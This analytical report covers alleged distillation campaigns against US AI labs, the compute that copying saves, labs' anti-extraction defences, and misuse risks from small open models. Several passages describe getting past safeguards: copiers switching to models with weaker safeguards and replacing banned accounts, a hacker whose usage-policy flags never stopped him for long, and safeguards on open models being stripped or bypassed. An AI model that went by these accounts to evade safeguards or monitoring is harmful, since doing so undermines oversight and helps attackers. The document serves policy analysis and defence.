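OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an effort that began in the first week of July to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

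Anthropic has published more about how it identified the companies, citing network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that saw the same activity. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. But *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American policy organisation SCSP, stresses that the counts are allegations by the providers that nobody has independently verified. The providers also have a commercial interest in presenting their rivals' progress as copying.

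Most of this data went into large models, but some of it may have reached small ones. Anthropic believes that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If Anthropic is right, and Alibaba still distills its small models from its large ones, part of the skill of the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 may have come indirectly from Claude. That skill can't have come from the 151 million exchanges in the table, though, because Qwen3.5-9B was already out in March.

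### What the two governments say

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged in a memo that coordinated campaigns were using tens of thousands of accounts to extract American models' abilities, ASIS International reported. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China), and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data.

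Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Data from those two could only have gone into later DeepSeek models. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which models were distilled into which, though it doesn't refute the general charge.

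China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on September 9, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by mid-September China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Alibaba, one of the accused companies, has denied a separate allegation about the supply of GPUs, according to SCSP, but that denial does not address the distillation charge.

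The dispute is over whether the companies had permission and whether they used deception to get access. The American side doesn't dispute that distillation itself is legitimate, and Anthropic points out that leading developers routinely distill their own models.

Both American companies want stricter export controls on chips. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the existing controls, because a company can copy abilities it lacks the chips to develop. It adds that large-scale copying also takes advanced chips, so limiting their supply would limit the copying. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has also called on Congress to legislate against such copying.

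### How much copying saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to work out whether copying could make up for having much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The savings from the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 differ so much between mathematics and science that they are weak evidence about a model's overall abilities. Epoch AI therefore looked at two broader cases. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons, although the mini models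 do clearly worse on some benchmarks, especially those that depend on knowledge.

An Epoch AI writer guesses from this patchy evidence that copying cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform like one with two-fifths of it. The saving can be much larger for a narrow ability.

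A shortage of copied text probably doesn't limit the saving. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, according to Epoch AI. That is about 7,700 tokens for each of 13 million exchanges, and 25 times the total DeepSeek needed for its student models. Lambert thinks that so much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

One technical reason to expect less from copying than the number of exchanges suggests is that customers of a closed model usually get text without the probabilities behind it. This rules out standard on-policy distillation, which saves a lot of compute. Copying is still possible without the probabilities, since DeepSeek's student models learned from text alone.

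The other reason, which Epoch AI takes from Lambert, is that good reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A company copying a model must still build the tasks and practice environments and pay for the training. The reported campaigns suggest that it can get help with part of this, since DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and Anthropic says that some copiers collect tens of thousands of practice tasks. The copier must still run the student model's training on its own chips.

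As SCSP says, benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of good Chinese engineering. SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The gap widened during 2025, when, according to the federal agencies, the copying was already under way, but the Chinese companies might have fallen further behind without the copying.

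The agencies' description of distillation as the "core" of these companies' strategy therefore goes beyond the public evidence. A several-fold saving in compute is valuable to a company that is short of chips. But MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI, and that would be hard to explain if their models got most of their ability from copying.

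### Defences and what they cost

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens taken.

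许 describes three layers of defence. Anthropic restricts what customers can do with a model's stored reasoning, and new accounts can no longer edit the conversation that precedes that reasoning. A classifier, a separate program that inspects requests, blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts with repeated attempts and charges them for the blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

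OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元. It also tests its defences with six AI models that try to extract reasoning, while a defending model checks whether each request is genuine. OpenAI says it aims to make copying slower and more expensive, and to reduce the amount of material copiers get.

A 99% cut can still leave plenty of data. If all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had yielded reasoning traces, 1% of them would be about 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. The true remainder would be smaller, because not every exchange yielded a trace. But copying one narrow ability may take very little data. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a 32B model's contest mathematics with 1,000 traces. Limiting volume therefore hinders the copying of a model's general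 ability more than the copying of a single skill.

Copiers can also switch to other models or accounts. Zhipu first tried to collect cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Just Security notes that after Anthropic banned accounts in the earlier campaigns, others replaced them within hours. For this reason, Anthropic wants other developers and resellers to adopt similar defences.

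Conversations that third parties record and sell are even harder to control, because the buyer never contacts the developer and the original user may have been an ordinary customer. SenseTime obtained data this way, and Martindale considers the practice a more elusive problem than direct collection. Measurements that show extraction falling could leave out this trade.

The federal agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. A September 2026 study reportedly found that some defences against distillation fail once the copier trains the student model further. Customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it.

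Anthropic says its classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, but even that rate can affect many people. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a copier, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 from copiers and 999 from ordinary customers, so more than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. That share would be smaller if copiers sent more of the traffic. Since September 24, customers have had to pay for wrongly blocked requests too.

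Ordinary users face other problems. Some developers had to rewrite software that edited earlier parts of a conversation. People whose accounts look suspicious may have to prove their identity. Anyone who sees only a summary of the reasoning will find it harder to find the error behind a wrong answer.

Developers lose revenue when they block copiers, because copiers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from copiers, and it admits that developers have a financial reason to do nothing.

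### Open-weight teachers

None of these defences protects a model whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads it can run it on their own hardware, where its developer sees no requests and has no accounts to ban. They can also see the model's full reasoning and token probabilities. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly permits people to train other models on its output.

The federal advisory blurs the distinction. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, so Moonshot would not have needed false accounts to learn from it.

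For a developer of small models, an open-weight teacher is often good enough. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so hiding a closed model's reasoning usually protects an ability only until an open model acquires it. Copying can shorten that delay. If a company trains a model on Claude's answers and then publishes the weights, others can distill the copied abilities from that model without querying Claude.

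The supply of such teachers depends on what a few companies decide to publish. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese developers released open models after R1's success, but Alibaba has since shown signs of moving towards closed releases. A company that stops releasing open models can withhold only its future ones, because it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

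## Which risks spread as small models catch up

The permanence of an open release matters most when the model can help someone do serious harm. The usual argument for worrying about small models has four steps:

1. A dangerous ability first appears in a large model that its developer guards.
2. Some time later, a smaller open-weight model has the same ability.
3. People run the smaller model on their own hardware.
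4. The developer's safeguards and monitoring no longer apply.

Some of these steps hold better than others, and the harm that follows depends on what an attacker needs besides a model.

### From a guarded model to an open copy

Most dangerous abilities probably appear first in large models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect this because the developers that spend the most on compute have the best models. They note exceptions in biology, where a specialised model can do a lot with little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. An ability that first appears in a model of that size may never go through a period when only a few developers control access to it.

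The safeguards on large models are also weaker than the argument assumes. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but none of these flags stopped him for long. Such misuse is hard to block because a criminal and an authorized security tester can make the same request, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

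There is good evidence that open models follow closed ones in capability. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tracked Chinese and American models since early 2025. Its results, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, show both groups improving, with the Chinese models always behind.

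Most of the strongest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, so when an ability first appears in an open model, it reaches people who can rent or buy servers. Models that run on a laptop gain the ability later, and may gain only part of it because small models hold fewer facts.

### What runs on cheap hardware

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed study of the third step. Puri measured how fast capable models have shrunk, and then how much computing power several kinds of fraud and disinformation would take. The study covers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is three times this report's limit for "small".

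For the first part, Puri collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. For each date and score, Puri took the models that had passed that score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. Puri's sources date from May 2025 or earlier, so the year probably ended around then.

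That rate is close to the densing law's, and Puri acknowledges the same weakness, that developers may tune models to the benchmarks. The measure would also fall if people uploaded more small models, even if the smallest model to reach the score stayed the same size. A score of 35% was modest even then, when the best model on the leaderboard had 52%.

For the second part, Puri reconstructed four kinds of campaign from past cases:

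- emails that tricked employees of the company Ubiquiti into transferring over $46 million in 2015
- a network of automated Twitter accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum
- phone scams that use a copy of a relative's voice
- fake nude images of real people, which criminals use for extortion

Puri estimated how much text, audio or imagery each campaign would need, measured the computing power that open models use to produce it, and varied the assumptions at random. Puri then widened the range of estimates tenfold in both directions to allow for anything the simulation had missed. For every campaign, a single older data-center chip or high-end Apple desktop chip could handle much of the range, and US export controls covered neither. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

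These results concern computing power, not whether the campaigns would succeed. Nobody received the simulated messages, and Puri says it is not yet proven that models of this size could carry out such campaigns. The simulation of the Ubiquiti fraud also assumes that the attackers already control the company email accounts they need. The real fraudsters had no language models in 2015. AI would have saved them some writing, but that was probably not the hardest part of the crime.

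Puri also considered whether governments could lower compute limits far enough to stop these campaigns, and reports that five ordinary uses of AI each take more compute than any of the campaigns. The last row below is calculated from Puri's settings for the Twitter campaign, which are 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by a model of 2 to 30 billion parameters.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) |
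|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call center | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email at a 1,000-person company | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of self-driving | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a system that recommends products or ads | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |
| Writing the posts for the Twitter campaign | 10¹⁶–6 × 10¹⁷ |

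On these figures, the Twitter campaign takes more compute than the call center or the email screening, so Puri's claim is too strong. The paper's email figure of 800,000 tokens is also too low, since Puri's inputs multiply to 10 million. The practical conclusion still holds, because a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop the protein research and the recommendation system. Even 6 × 10¹⁷ operations would cost less than a dollar at the GPU prices assumed for New York's distillation clause, or a few dollars if the chips run less efficiently when generating text.

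### What developers can no longer see

A developer can't stop people from distilling an open model, and it can't see or block their misuse of one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid monitoring. Published figures on misuse therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

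Open models often have safeguards too, but users can remove them (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). Many attackers don't even need to. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said the safeguards on the older open models that attackers favor are easy to overcome, and that someone who gets a refusal can just start again (Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026).

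The fourth step is still only partly true, because the developer is not the only one who can notice an attack. A fraudster has to receive money, a hacker has to enter someone's network, and a person who wants to make a pathogen needs materials and equipment. Banks, network operators and suppliers can watch for these whatever model the attacker uses. How much protection that gives depends on the type of harm:

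| Harm | What the model has to provide | Can small models provide it? | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and fraud | fluent text, speech or images | yes, for short pieces | an audience, accounts, a way to collect money |
| Cyberattacks | many correct steps with tools | partly | a system with a weakness |
| Biological weapons | specialist knowledge, help when something fails | less well than large models | laboratory skill, materials, equipment |

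### Persuasion and fraud

Small models have been good enough to produce short deceptive content for some time. Puri cites an experiment in which open models as small as 7B were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. In other studies Puri cites, people recognised fake images and synthetic speech only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The image models had under a billion parameters, and some of the speech models had under 10 million.

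The risk of these harms has largely spread to small models already. It is less clear how much damage small models have done. The FBI counted $2.9 billion in losses from fraudulent business emails in 2023 and named generative AI as one cause, but investigators rarely disclose which model a criminal used. Persuading someone in an experiment is also easier than reaching millions of people who are free to ignore the message. Puri treats the size of the Brexit campaign as a sign of what a harmful campaign requires, but the number of posts doesn't show whether they changed any votes.

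Better safeguards inside models would not help much here, even if nobody could remove them. As Puri notes, the script for a phone scam can read much like the script for an honest sales call. The deception lies in who is calling and what happens to the money, and a filter that reads only the text can't check either.

### Cyberattacks

An intrusion takes many steps, and small models are weaker at long tasks than at single tool calls. But an unreliable model is more useful to an attacker than to an ordinary business. A company could not serve customers with an agent that succeeds 2% of the time, but an attacker who tries it on 100 unrelated targets has about an 87% chance of getting into at least one.

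Attackers have begun to work this way. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that the spread of AI tools would "highly likely expand access" to intrusion. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combine software written for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The resulting agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people working without such software, and they cost little to run.

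CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. One attacker targeting a healthcare organisation in Argentina gave an agent only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. Loui credits much of this to the harness, the software around the model, which can turn even an older open model into a powerful tool.

The NCSC also gives reasons not to overstate the change. None of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The attacks leave many traces for defenders to find, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. Good security practice can prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. It published no figures for the rise.

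This evidence concerns open models in general, not small ones specifically. The NCSC does not give the size of the models, and the example Loui named was DeepSeek, whose main models are very large. Uren believes that Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, would now give the hacker of the 14 companies the same degree of automation. His judgment is informed, but nobody has tested it by repeating the attacks. Uren also thinks that open models mainly speed up the work of experts and can't yet run a whole campaign unaided. The Argentine case casts some doubt on this view, which dates from June.

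### Biological weapons

A text model's answers can do biological harm only if a person acts on them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that stand in for parts of the work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

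Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

The trial does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they failed.

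The study's other results suggest why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to watch than to read about. The models often gave wrong answers on the task requiring the most exact technical detail, and novices could not always recognise the errors. Over time, people who used AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

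Hong and colleagues tested the leading models of mid-2025, not small ones. A small model would presumably have helped less then, because it knew fewer specialist facts. Models that run on home hardware have now caught up with those leading models on many general tests, so the trial is a rough guide to how much a good home model might help a novice. It can't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do, or how much they would help a trained biologist. The researchers also provided the laboratory and its supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

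### The defenders' head start

Pilz and colleagues make the main case against treating the spread of an ability as a disaster in itself. They write the performance p of a model as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where i is the money spent on compute, f_h is the number of operations that the money buys, and f_a is the performance that the best algorithms get from those operations. Hardware and algorithms both improve each year, which has two effects. A fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a fixed budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again. By the time a dangerous ability reaches others, defenders can therefore have something stronger.

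Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". Their basic model assumes that people have only the abilities of AI models they train themselves, but they warn that a developer who publishes a model's parameters ends the period at once. Distillation can also shorten it. They say the leading developer's head start helps little if the developer doesn't notice the ability, if performance approaches a ceiling, or if the field favors attack so strongly that a better model doesn't help the defender.

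The leading AI models are now about four to seven months ahead of open-weight models in cyber skills, and further ahead of models that fit on a home computer. On December 1, 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, which had no deliberately planted flaws. If the same lag applies, an open-weight model will solve it by about the middle of 2027. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

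A short head start can be enough to find and fix many weaknesses. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a one-month trial in which nine UK government organisations used AI models to search their own software. It cost £13,000 in tokens. The organisations fixed every critical weakness the models found, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited them. Software makers are working on a much larger scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

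But defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to a warning from David Chismon of the NCSC that Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a faulty repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Johnson notes that hurried updates appear to have contributed to recent outages in the United States. The attacks of autumn 2026 relied on weaknesses that organisations should already have fixed, so a few more months of warning would not have helped those that hadn't acted on earlier warnings.

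In biology, the most useful preparations would still work after a capable model had spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Puri recommends similar safeguards on materials, as well as public education and faster incident reporting to address fraud and disinformation. These measures take money and coordination, and most can't be built from nothing in a few months, so governments would have to start before the ability appears.

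Uren thinks keeping dangerous models away from criminals is a lost cause and wants governments to concentrate on securing their systems. That is reasonable advice for hacking, where a repaired weakness stays repaired. It fits biology less well, because even a better model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped design. For abilities that favor attack this strongly, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict development and the release of parameters, or developers may have to pause development together. A pause is likely to work only while few developers have the ability.
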